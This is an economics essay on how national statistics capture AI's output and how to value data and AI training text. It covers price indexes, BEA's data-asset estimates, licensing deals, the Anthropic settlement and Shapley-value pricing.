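Statisticians already adjust computer prices for quality. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of the American consumer price index, in which the price of a computer with fixed characteristics fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Few people in 2018 wanted a 2005 computer, but statisticians had to compare computers of the same quality.

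Korinek and McKelvey track the price of the cheapest AI model that reaches a given score on standard tests. That price, measured per token (roughly a word fragment), falls by about 97 percent a year. Newer models write longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly, by about 94 percent a year. The example below uses the 94 percent rate and assumes that spending grows about as fast as actual spending on AI computing did.

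| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $240 million | +140% |
| Price per unit of capability | $10.00 | $0.60 | −94% |
| Units bought | 10 million | 400 million | +3,900% |

Customers spend 2.4 times as much and get 40 times as many units. For training, Korinek and McKelvey use a slower rate of improvement, with the computing needed to train a model of given ability falling by about two-thirds a year. They combine the two parts to get their overall growth rate.

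Valued at 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, slightly more than the whole American economy. Customers use that much AI only because its price has fallen so far since 2023. The figure therefore measures how much a given budget can buy and is a poor guide to how much better off the buyers are.

Conversable Economist raises a similar objection. Quality adjustment tracks what producers supply, but extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. A person whose question a 2023 model already answered correctly now gets a cheaper answer, but not one that is 16 times as useful. Test scores are also a problem because a model can do much better on a test without becoming much more useful at work.

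Korinek and McKelvey accept most of this. They say that the link between tests and economic value is uncertain, that people use powerful models for simple tasks, and that their figures describe potential economic impact. They reply that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had overstated the quality gains somewhat. They also expect AI to differ from earlier technologies, such as computer chips, whose benefits depended on human workers using them. If AI can replace those workers, its growing capacity could raise GDP much more directly.

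I find this reply persuasive as a reason to collect the data, but it does not turn units of capability into units of GDP.

Much of the AI that businesses buy is an intermediate input. A better price index would raise the measured output of AI firms and the measured inputs of their customers by the same amount, and real GDP would rise only if the customers produced more. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final products. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasuring AI currently has a material effect on the headline figures.

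### Productivity in the industries that use AI

If AI makes its users more productive, industries that use it heavily should outperform the rest. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) tests this with data on 61 private industries. The paper classes industries in the top quarter for AI use in 2022 as AI-intensive, and compares how their growth changed after 2021 with the change in other industries.

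In the AI-intensive industries, average growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rose from about 0.7 percent a year before 2022 to 2.0 percent in 2022 and 2023. In industries that used little AI, it fell from 0.5 percent to −0.4 percent. In the full statistical model, the AI-intensive industries gained about 2 percentage points a year in TFP growth relative to the others, and 1 point in growth of output per hour. A good part of the TFP gap comes from the decline in the other industries, and that decline may be unrelated to AI.

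Sorting the sectors by their AI use in 2018, as Highfill and Samuels also do, adds finance to the AI-intensive group and removes education. The productivity effects are then still positive but no longer statistically significant, although the results for both groupings suggest that AI saves labour.

The timing is also a reason to doubt the study, because only 5.2 percent of firms reported using AI in 2022, including those that had only tested it, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. If firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, their productivity would have to grow an extra 20 percent a year to raise the whole industry's productivity by an extra 2 percent. The study also does not separate industries that use AI from those that make it.

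Later evidence is mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge AI's effect on the whole economy to be small so far and attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to earlier causes.

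### Paid activity that GDP misses

The largest known gap in official figures on AI involves Nvidia's chips, not unpaid work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them, and sells many of them abroad to companies that build servers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces what happens when those servers reach an American data centre.

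Suppose an American company imports a server for $50,000, of which $10,000 goes to the chip's manufacturer, $30,000 to Nvidia and $10,000 to the server maker. American statisticians add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but they record no export because no chip left the United States and no foreign buyer paid separately for the design. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing is done, correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its GDP, so the $30,000 appears in no country's GDP.

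Epoch AI estimates that the omission has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If so, the import subtractions in the Federal Reserve and Bank of Italy estimates are too large, because they remove American design work along with foreign manufacturing. International guidelines already call for recording such sales as exports. The BEA told Epoch AI that customs documents do not contain the necessary information. It also faced objections in 2014 to counting goods made overseas as American exports.

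Statisticians count Nvidia's profits when they add up incomes but not when they add up spending. The two totals should match, and this omission alone would make the income total higher. In early 2026 the income total was 0.9 percent lower than the spending total, so other errors evidently outweigh this one.

Goldman Sachs analysts found a similar shortfall using company revenues. They estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, but official GDP included only $45 billion of it (Fortune, 2025).

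Paying every writer whose work went into a model would not close these gaps. Nvidia's design work would still be missing from exports. Nvidia alone earned around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, nearly half of Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI GDP. Statisticians would still count AI software in the same category as payroll programs, and they would still lack a price index for a chatbot that improves every few months. Economists therefore cannot assume that unpaid writing explains why AI activity is missing from GDP.

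## How large is the data asset when only firms' own costs are counted?

American businesses and governments spent about $875 billion making data for their own use in 2024, according to experimental estimates from BEA. Much of this spending has nothing to do with AI. The total includes part of the pay of engineers who collect web pages for AI developers, but also of detectives, building inspectors and medical secretaries.

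Official GDP does not yet count this spending as investment. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the BEA economist José Bayoán Santiago Calderón estimates the value of data by adding up firms' own costs.

### How BEA adds up the costs

BEA used official job descriptions to select about 70 occupations and groups of occupations that produce data, out of about 830 occupations covered by American wage surveys. For each one, it then measured what fraction of online job advertisements asked for a skill used in producing data, such as digitising records or managing databases. BEA uses this fraction to estimate the share of working time that people in the occupation spend on making data. The estimate is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 for database administrators, 40 for detectives, 30 for accountants and 10 for software developers.

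Some of this work is already in GDP as research or software, so BEA reduces the shares to avoid counting it twice. If an occupation has a data share of 40 percent but a fifth of its members mainly do research, BEA lowers the share to 32 percent.

The rest is multiplication:

investment in data = α × Σ (E × W × τ)

For each occupation, E is the number of employees, W is their average pay and τ is the share of their time spent on data. The factor α raises labour costs to full costs. BEA calculates α by dividing the total output of two industries that do similar work, data processing and computer programming, by their labour costs and averaging the result over ten years. The factor therefore includes an allowance for equipment, electricity, purchased services and profit.

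BEA applies the formula to whole industries, but it is easier to follow for one firm. Suppose an AI developer employs the people below.

| Occupation | Total pay | Share of time on data | Pay counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database architects | $2 million | 60% | $1.2 million |
| Software developers | $10 million | 10% | $1.0 million |
| Data scientists | $2 million | 40% | $0.8 million |
| Total | $14 million | | $3.0 million |

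If α is 2, the firm has invested $6 million in data, which raises its recorded profit before depreciation, and GDP, by the same amount.

BEA adjusts this spending for inflation using a price index that tracks growth in pay and the prices of purchased inputs, minus productivity growth in the two comparison industries. It assumes that data loses a third of its remaining value each year. Suppose our developer spends $6.3 million in the second year, when prices are 5 percent higher. That spending produces another $6 million of data at first-year prices. The first year's data is now worth $4 million, so the firm owns $10 million of data in all.

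For government data, BEA adds only the yearly depreciation to GDP, because statisticians already value most government output at cost, including the wages of people who make data.

### What this adds to American growth

Investment in data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. After adjusting for prices, it grew about 4.5 percent a year. Professional and technical services, government, and finance and insurance invested the most. The information sector, which includes many internet companies, was in the next-highest group.

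Counting data as an asset raises average GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year. The effect is small because adding an asset to every year's GDP changes growth only if investment in that asset grows at a different rate from the rest of the economy. Data investment was about 3 percent of GDP and grew roughly 2.4 percentage points faster than GDP, which adds about 0.07 percentage points (3 percent of 2.4) to annual growth.

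Counting data as an asset also changes how much growth is attributed to each source. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) adds this asset to a simplified version of the official productivity accounts. The table shows how many percentage points each source contributed to average annual growth from 2002 to 2024.

| Source of growth | Without data | With data |
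|---|---|---|
| IT capital, including data | 0.380 | 0.513 |
| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| GDP growth | 2.203 | 2.275 |

Counting data as an asset raises the contribution of IT capital by about a third. Data contributes 0.153 points, but the contributions of software and computers fall a little because they are weighted by income, some of which is now attributed to data. Total factor productivity grows slightly more slowly because some previously unexplained growth is now attributed to data.

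These results cover all data in the economy over 22 years, so they are not estimates of AI's effect. Data fell from about 36 to 32 percent of private investment in intellectual property between 1997 and 2024, because investment in software grew faster. This may be partly because BEA uses the same time shares for every year. If software developers spend more of their day on data now than in 1997, the series does not reflect the change.

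### Why estimates differ so much

BEA's previous estimate was far lower. Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022), in *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, estimated investment at $84 billion in 2002 and $186 billion in 2021. They covered only businesses, while the new estimate adds government and treats the self-employed more fully. But they included data analysis, which the new estimate leaves out because the 2025 SNA separates making data from using it.

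The two methods treat working time differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Both start with the share of advertisements that mention data skills, but the earlier method multiplied this share by a score for how closely the occupation resembled a data-intensive one, such as statistician. If half the advertisements for a job mentioned data skills and its score was 50 percent, the earlier method gave the job a time share of 25 percent, while the 2026 method would start from 50 percent.

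*Toward Data as an Asset in the System of National Accounts* (Mitchell, Heys and colleagues) reports similar gaps between other estimates. For the United States in 2020, BEA's earlier method gave 0.8 percent of GDP, while an OECD method gave 4.4 percent. The OECD method also used job advertisements but scored them with a language-processing program. Canada's statistical office chose its occupations and time shares by judgement, then added 50 percent for other costs and 3 percent for the use of capital.

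The British government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) gives the highest estimate of investment, £287 billion to £303 billion. That estimate also counts research and development, purchased software and artistic works, most of which are already in GDP. Leaving out these categories cuts the public-sector estimate from about £47 billion to £31 billion.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Annual investment |
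|---|---|---|---|
| US, BEA's earlier method | 2020 | Business data, including analysis | 0.8% of GDP |
| US, BEA's 2026 method | 2022 | Business and government data, without analysis | About 3% of GDP |
| US, OECD method | 2020 | Data work identified from job advertisements | 4.4% of GDP |
| Canada, statistical office | 2018 | Data, databases and data science | 1.8% of GDP |
| Canada, OECD method | 2018 | Data work identified from job advertisements | 3.1% of GDP |
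| UK, government report | 2024 | Data, analysis, research, software and artistic works | 11–12% of value added |

Estimates of the total stock also depend on how long data is assumed to last. Canada's statisticians assumed 25 years, and Australia's assumed an average of three. There is little evidence for either figure, and a single average has to cover data with very different lifespans, such as a week's delivery records and a map of the seabed.

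### What the costs leave out

Suppose the developer in the example used its data team to download a trillion words from the web. BEA's method would record $6 million for engineers, servers and other costs, the same amount it would record if the team had collected only a billion words. The formula omits the writers' work because they are not on the developer's payroll.

The formula also doesn't distinguish scarce data from worthless data. If one team spends $1 million digitising the only surviving recordings of a language, and another spends $1 million saving spam pages that its employer later deletes, the formula values both datasets at $1 million. In principle, statisticians should exclude files that bring no benefit, but they can't identify those files from occupations and wages.

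Paying for the text would barely change this estimate either. BEA includes only data that firms make for themselves and records purchased data elsewhere. The method also starts from payrolls and uses an industry-wide average for other costs, so a $60 million licence fee paid by one developer would have almost no effect. That average probably understates the computing costs of AI developers, which spend unusually heavily on computers per engineer.

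The British report acknowledges that a firm will also appear to invest less in data if it uses AI to produce that data more cheaply. If software agents let our developer collect the same trillion words for $3 million, its recorded investment would halve. The measured quantity would stay the same if the price index also halved, but BEA's index uses average productivity growth across two industries over five years, so it would probably miss most of such a sudden saving.

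### Inferring data's value from forecasts

Economists can also value data by what it does for the firm that owns it. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, reason that firms use data to predict things such as demand and costs, and that better predictions prevent expensive mistakes. Researchers cannot observe most of these predictions, but many listed companies publish a forecast of their annual sales. The paper uses the accuracy of these forecasts as a proxy for how much data a company has.

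The study compares about 12,500 sales forecasts with actual sales. A company that forecasts $110 million and sells $100 million has missed by about 9.5 percent of the midpoint between the two, which gives a squared error of 0.009. The average squared error in the sample is 0.0205. Bhutani and colleagues estimate that unforeseeable shocks account for 0.0047 of this, leaving 0.0158. They define the stock of data as one divided by this remaining error, so a company with smaller errors is counted as having more data. The sample average gives a stock of about 63.

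Next, they separate the company's own data from public knowledge, which they measure by how well last year's sales predict this year's. They also separate new data from what is left of the old. In their model, the fraction of data that becomes useless each year is

1 − 1 / (ρ² + σ²Ω)

where Ω is the stock of data, ρ measures how far business conditions carry over from one year to the next, and σ² measures how much they change unpredictably. With their estimates of 0.815 for ρ and 0.0562 for σ², a stock of 63 loses about 76 percent of its value in a year, while a stock half as large loses about 59 percent. Precise forecasts suffer more when conditions change. BEA's assumption of one-third is much lower than either figure.

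Bhutani and colleagues estimate how much profits rise as forecast errors fall, and use this to put a dollar value on new data. They allow for the possibility that profitable companies make more sales and so collect more data. Extended to the whole economy, their estimate is about 1.5 percent of GDP and has been fairly stable for two decades.

Only half of that figure is comparable with BEA's. Fernald (2026), in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, points out that the study measures investment of about 0.75 percent of GDP and then assumes that customers received unrecorded benefits of equal value in exchange for their data. He thinks even 0.75 percent is too high and would cut it to about 0.5 percent, because the study's measure of public knowledge is out of date. Most companies issued their 2008 forecasts in the first quarter of that year, when published figures already showed falling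 retail sales and employment. That measure used only 2007 sales, so the study treated widely known bad news as the companies' private data.

Papanikolaou (2026), in *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, doubts that better data explains the higher profits. Good managers may both forecast well and run profitable companies. When Bhutani and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between companies, the estimated link between forecast errors and profits shrank by about half but remained statistically significant. Managers may also overreact or underreact to news, which would make a company with plenty of data look as though it had little.

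The study counts only the value data has in improving a company's forecasts, so its low result does not show that BEA's figure is too high. Fernald gives Google as an example of a company whose data is valuable mainly for other reasons. Papanikolaou mentions the payments company Klarna, which uses data to train AI customer service agents and so saves on labour. Training text also has value beyond forecasting, since a trillion words of web text may make a chatbot much better at answering questions without helping its developer predict next year's sales.

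### Profits from data and the case for using costs

In *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* (2025), the economist Dan Ciuriak argues that data is worth much more than it costs to collect. A company with far more data than its rivals can earn profits that they can't compete away. Economists call these profits rents, but the SNA uses "rent" to mean payments for unproduced assets.

Ciuriak estimates these rents at $610 billion a year in the United States, or 2.2 percent of GDP. He starts from the rise in net operating surplus, a broad measure of profits, from 20.2 percent of GDP in 1980 to 25 percent in 2023. He uses the decline in what American companies earn abroad from older intellectual property, such as patents, to estimate how much of the higher profit share came from data. He calls the result a back-of-the-envelope guess. He cautions that companies moved intellectual property to tax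 havens, which reduced the foreign earnings for reasons unrelated to data, and that some of the profits he assigns to data probably came from algorithms.

Ciuriak adds his 2.2 percent to BEA's earlier estimate of data investment to get a total contribution of nearly 3 percent of GDP. But the profits he uses are already in GDP, so even if he is right about which asset earned them, it does not follow that another $610 billion of output is missing.

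Statisticians have practical reasons for valuing data by its costs. Mitchell and colleagues cite a survey in which 36.9 percent of large European businesses analysed data but only 4.6 percent of businesses bought any, so most data has no market price. Statisticians could in principle value it by the income they expect it to earn, but all countries can compile costs and compare the results. They also use costs to value software and research that firms produce for themselves, and a productivity calculation needs its assets valued on a consistent basis.

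The drawback of this consistency is that statisticians who measure an output by adding up its inputs cannot use the result to tell whether producers have become more efficient. Samuels and colleagues note that, for this reason, government has zero TFP growth by definition. BEA avoids the same result for data only because its price index uses productivity growth from other industries.

Across a whole economy, costs are still a reasonable guide to the value of inputs that firms pay for. Firms won't keep spending on data unless they expect it to earn at least what it costs, and some of their successes and failures will cancel out in the total. This reasoning is much weaker for text that a developer can copy for free. The developer only has to decide whether the text is worth the cost of downloading and cleaning, and we can't infer from that decision how much it would have been willing to pay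 the writers.

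## What would the training text be worth if its writers had been paid?

When a developer copies text for free, economists have to estimate what it is worth. They can estimate the cost of having the text written again, look at what developers have paid for similar text, or measure how much worse a model performs without it. For the same ten trillion words, these methods give estimates from a few billion dollars to several trillion.

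### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel value training text at its replacement cost, which is what a developer would have to pay people to write an equally useful collection of text from scratch. They compared the replacement cost of each model's text with the cost of training the model, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The training cost covers hardware, electricity and, for some models, engineers' pay.

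Developers often disclose how much text they used but rarely what it was, so the study gives every word the same price. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That is 1,800 words an hour, or about 0.21 cents a word. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150, and ten trillion words would cost about $21 billion.

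Even at these rates, for every model in the study, the text would have cost more than the training, generally 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. It rises when a developer finds a cheaper way to train on the same text. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations. It was more than a tenth of revenue at eight of them, including three where it was more than total revenue.

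### Reasons to doubt the $21 billion

The assumptions are deliberately low. Writing thirty words a minute leaves no time for thought, research or editing. At that speed Kandpal and Raffel would have written their own paper in about two hours, but they admit it took considerably longer. By their formula, the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, but the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing it. That is 80 cents a word, nearly 400 times the formula's rate, and ten trillion words at that price would cost $8 trillion. Most web text took far less work than an encyclopedia, but developers increasingly look for educational text, which costs much more to write than the formula's rate.

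Other parts of the calculation make the figure too high. Web text is full of copies, such as the same press release on hundreds of sites, and the formula includes the cost of writing each copy from scratch. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which repeating text four times caused little loss of quality. If that holds for the largest models, 2.5 trillion words used four times would be nearly as useful as ten trillion different words, and would cost $5.3 billion to write. Replacement cost is the cost of an equally useful collection, so the lower figure fits better.

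Most of the text also had other readers. A newspaper's subscribers and advertisers have already paid for a reporter's story, and the reporter did no extra work to produce the developer's copy. Charging the developer for all of the reporter's time would ignore what those others paid, just as charging a wool buyer the whole cost of raising a sheep would ignore what the farmer will earn from the meat.

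Adding up the estimates for different models makes the problem worse. If ten developers train on the same ten trillion words, the total is $210 billion, but that counts the same $21 billion of writing ten times. GDP also measures a single year's production, and people took more than a year to write the text. If they wrote it at an even pace over 20 years, the replacement cost is about $1 billion a year for the whole world.

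The replacement cost is also not necessarily what any developer would have paid. Developers chose to use trillions of words when almost all of them were free. A developer facing a $21 billion bill would probably use fewer words, repeat them more often and spend more on computing. Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" models, which would be trained with the best split of a fixed budget between text and computing.

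### What developers have paid for text

Contracts are better evidence of what developers are willing to pay, but few have public prices. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals for text, images and other data. Only the 16 with disclosed amounts could be totaled, and they came to $677.3 million, about 3 percent of the replacement cost of ten trillion words. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and the only one of these with a public figure was worth $2,500.

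*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists the terms of some of the largest deals. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI also pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year. Amazon's licence from the New York Times is worth $20 million to $25 million a year. The published terms don't include word counts, so they can't be used to calculate a price per word.

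Microsoft paid the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 to license each non-fiction title. HarperCollins splits the money equally with the author. For a 70,000-word book, the full payment is about 7 cents a word, 33 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate.

Forum text is much cheaper. Before its shares began trading in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years, according to Fortune (2024). Reddit also reported that its users had written more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, which works out to 1.2 cents per post or comment. If the average one is 30 words long, the price is 0.04 cents a word. That is about a fifth of what Kandpal and Raffel would pay a typist on the minimum wage, at their speed of 30 words a minute. A single buyer pays even less for each old comment, because the $203 million combines several contracts and probably covers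 new posts too.

The table compares these prices. It also includes a court settlement with authors, described below.

| Evidence | Payment | Words | Cents per word | Ten trillion words at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licences | 1.2 cents per item | 30 (assumed) | 0.04 | $4 billion |
| Kandpal and Raffel's formula | $3.85 an hour | 1,800 an hour | 0.2 | $21 billion |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,100 per book | 70,000 (assumed) | 4 | $440 billion |
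| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 per book | 70,000 (assumed) | 7 | $710 billion |
| Britannica's actual cost | $32 million | 40 million | 80 | $8 trillion |

Reddit's licensing business has grown since 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*, reports "other revenue" of $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 35 percent in a year. PPC Land describes this category as mainly data licences. It made up only about 5 percent of Reddit's revenue, and nearly all the rest came from advertising.

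Developers also pay people to write new text. Mercor, a company that finds experts to write training material for AI laboratories, had annual revenue of about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That equals two-thirds of the total for the disclosed deals that Jia and colleagues found. Kandpal and Raffel cite annotation pay of up to $50 an hour. At that rate, an expert who writes 500 words an hour costs 10 cents a word.

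Developers pay this much because they can ask the experts for exactly what a model lacks, such as worked solutions to problems it gets wrong. A user's detailed correction is nearly the same work, so annotators' pay is a reasonable guide to its value, but a poor guide to the value of a forum post that no developer requested.

### Why the Anthropic settlement is not a price for training

In July 2026 an American court gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate websites. The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,100 each. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of them. These claimants share the whole fund after legal fees and expenses. The court cut the fees to about $102 million, according to Authors Guild's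 *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so claimants should receive roughly $3,170 per work before other expenses are deducted.

Anthropic was paying for having acquired books from pirate sites, not for training on them, so the payment is not the price of a book as training material. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) explains that a judge had already ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal but that acquiring them from pirate sites was. Anthropic has stated that none of the pirated files were in the training text of any language model it has released commercially. The settlement requires it to destroy the files, and the authors give up only their claims over past downloading and copying.

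The settlement amount reflects copyright law more than the books' usefulness. The Authors Guild quotes the court's comparison of the amount with the legal minimum of $750 per work. The settlement is four times that minimum. Every claimed work gets the same share, whether it is a bestseller or a forgotten manual. Statisticians would probably treat such a payment as compensation for damage, which is a transfer of money and not a purchase of goods or services.

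The ruling on training also affects what a licence is worth. If a developer may train on any book it has bought, it could buy a $20 copy and pay to scan it instead of paying $5,000 for a licence. At $20, the text of a 70,000-word book costs 0.03 cents a word, less per word than a Reddit comment. Dozens of other copyright cases are still in the courts, and a ruling against developers could raise the price of the same book many times over without changing what a model learns from it.

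### Why large deals say little about the average forum post

Some licence fees pay for settling or avoiding a lawsuit as well as for text. Jia and colleagues mark four of their 73 deals as connected with litigation and suggest that the prospect of a court case influenced such agreements. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal. Someone who posted an anonymous gardening tip in 2015 is unlikely to sue, so a developer would not have this reason to pay them.

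Recent AI licensing deals are also less and less about training, according to a tracker described in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work in its answers. Using an article only to check a fact may earn its publisher less than other uses, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026).

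Publishers can charge for current news because old text is no substitute for it. A chatbot that answers a question about last night's election needs reports written since the polls closed. Anthropic first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026. In *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, Ehsan (2026) links the deal to election night. Later that month, Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta had signed a multi-year licence with Condé Nast, a magazine publisher.

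Public prices also come from unusual sellers. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's agreement the exception. Developers negotiate with companies that control large archives, because a separate contract for one person's comments would cost more to draw up than the comments are worth. Ordinary writers also compete with free text. Kandpal and Raffel list openly licensed and public-domain collections containing hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

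More deals would not necessarily produce one price for each kind of text. In *Valuing Data*, Sargent and Denniston (2023) regard market prices as the ideal way to value data, but only where statisticians can observe enough sales. Buyers discover what data is worth only after getting it, and sellers can't let them inspect the text first because a buyer could then copy it. Private contracts also make it easy for sellers to charge each buyer a different price.

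Even a good price for forum text would cover more than the writer's work, because Reddit's customers also pay the company to host, sort and moderate the posts, and for legal permission to use them. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, only seven pay the people who created the material. In one of them, the French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of the licensing revenue, following pressure from their union.

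### What a model loses without a source

Researchers can measure how much a source improves a model, which doesn't depend on the circumstances of a particular negotiation. They train the model once with the source and once without it. The difference in performance is the source's marginal contribution.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that the value a single work adds to an enormous collection is often close to zero. If a developer removes one article about the French Revolution, thousands of others remain. The text as a whole still has value, because a model trained on no text can't do anything.

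A rough calculation shows how far the two values can diverge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that performance improves with the amount of text according to a power law, typically with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, doubling the text reduces a model's avoidable errors by about 19 percent, while removing 1 percent of the text increases them by about 0.3 percent. If the developer lost $100 million in profit each time these errors rose by 1 percent, the last 1 percent of the text would be worth $30 million to it. At that price, all ten trillion words would cost $3 billion, and a novelist would receive $21 for a 70,000-word novel. But if the developer lost all the text at once, it would lose the whole business.

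The $100 million is an invented figure, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas caution that nobody knows whether gains in technical performance translate into economic returns in the same way. The evidence is also sparse beyond about 15 trillion word fragments of public text.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

When sources can replace one another, their marginal contributions add up to less than the value of the model. The Shapley value divides the full value among the sources. Each source gets the average of what it adds when the sources are added one at a time, in every possible order.

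Suppose a developer has two newspapers and an archive of computer code. A model trained on either newspaper alone is worth $60 million. Because the papers mostly cover the same events, a model trained on both is worth only $72 million. The code adds $30 million whatever else the developer uses, so a model trained on all three sources is worth $102 million. The table shows what each source adds, in millions of dollars.

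| Order in which sources are added | Newspaper A | Newspaper B | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, code | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| A, code, B | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| B, A, code | 12 | 60 | 30 |
| B, code, A | 12 | 60 | 30 |
| Code, A, B | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Code, B, A | 12 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **36** | **36** | **30** |
| **Loss if only this source is removed** | **12** | **12** | **30** |

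The Shapley values add up to the model's full value of $102 million. The losses from removing one source at a time add up to $54 million, which leaves nearly half of that value unassigned. The two methods also rank the sources differently, since each newspaper is worth more than the code by Shapley value but less than half as much as the code by removal.

The price could differ from both numbers. A developer that already has newspaper B would pay at most $12 million for newspaper A, whatever its Shapley value. If the newspapers negotiate together and can both withhold their articles, the developer might pay up to $72 million, the amount it would lose without them. The Shapley values split this sum equally between the newspapers. Writers can therefore earn much more by bargaining as a group, even though the text and the model stay the same.

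### Applying these methods to language models

Calculating exact Shapley values for a large model is impossible in practice. The developer would need to know what a model trained on each possible combination of sources is worth. Three sources form eight combinations, counting the empty one, and forty form more than a trillion. Even the simpler removal test needs a new training run for every source, so researchers use approximations. Kandpal and Raffel describe methods that estimate a passage's effect from the mathematics of the training process or from changes in the model between stages of training. Many of these methods still take too much computation for the largest models. Comparing a model's answers with its training text takes less, but Kandpal and Raffel think it is probably too inaccurate for deciding what to pay people.

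Jia and colleagues propose training small models on samples of the data and using the results to predict how much each source would improve a large one. Buyers could use these predictions to bid for a bundle of data, and the sellers could divide the money according to Shapley values. Jia and colleagues have not built such a market, and they acknowledge that contributors might learn to write text that raises the score without making the data more useful.

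Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, simulated a market of this kind using real language models and datasets of mathematical problems, medical diagnoses and questions about the physical world. Developers that chose data by its estimated contribution got better performance per dollar. This is evidence that measured contribution can help a buyer choose between datasets, which is easier than finding a fair price for one.

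In their theory, the most a developer will pay for a dataset depends on how much the dataset adds to what it already has and on its remaining budget. The seller's best price is always the most that one of the buyers will pay. Suppose one developer would gain $10 million from a dataset and can afford to pay that much, while another would gain $30 million but has only $6 million left. The seller can earn $10 million from the first developer alone or $6 million from each of them, so it charges $6 million and earns $12 million. The dataset creates gains of $40 million, but its price depends on the second developer's budget. If that developer left the market, the price would rise to $10 million.

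Zhang and colleagues also argue that developers gain in the long run by paying the seller's best price, because underpaid sellers eventually stop supplying data. They assume this reaction in their model and do not test it on real sellers. It is plausible for annotators and for newspapers that may close. The argument applies less to old forum posts, because developers already have copies and the writers can't take them back.

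### Should data count as labour?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued for more than a decade that people should be paid when technology companies profit from their data. In a 2018 article, Lanier, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and two co-authors asked whether society should treat data as labour. They contrasted this with the usual view of data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that companies are free to collect. They argued that payment would encourage people to supply better data, and that organisations like trade unions could bargain for them. Jia and colleagues build on these ideas and describe related proposals, including data cooperatives and "data dividends" that would return some of the profits to contributors.

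One objection is that most people would receive very little. In the third quarter of 2026, if Reddit had split all $48 million of its "other revenue" equally among its 130 million daily users, each would have received about 37 cents. Jia and colleagues accept that prices for abundant, replaceable data could keep falling as contributors undercut one another.

Supporters can reply that writers are paid little because they negotiate alone or not at all. The example of the two newspapers and the journalists' share at Le Monde both support this reply. But a union gains bargaining power only if it can withhold something the developer needs. Even a union of every user of one gardening forum would compete with every other gardening forum and with the copies that developers already hold.

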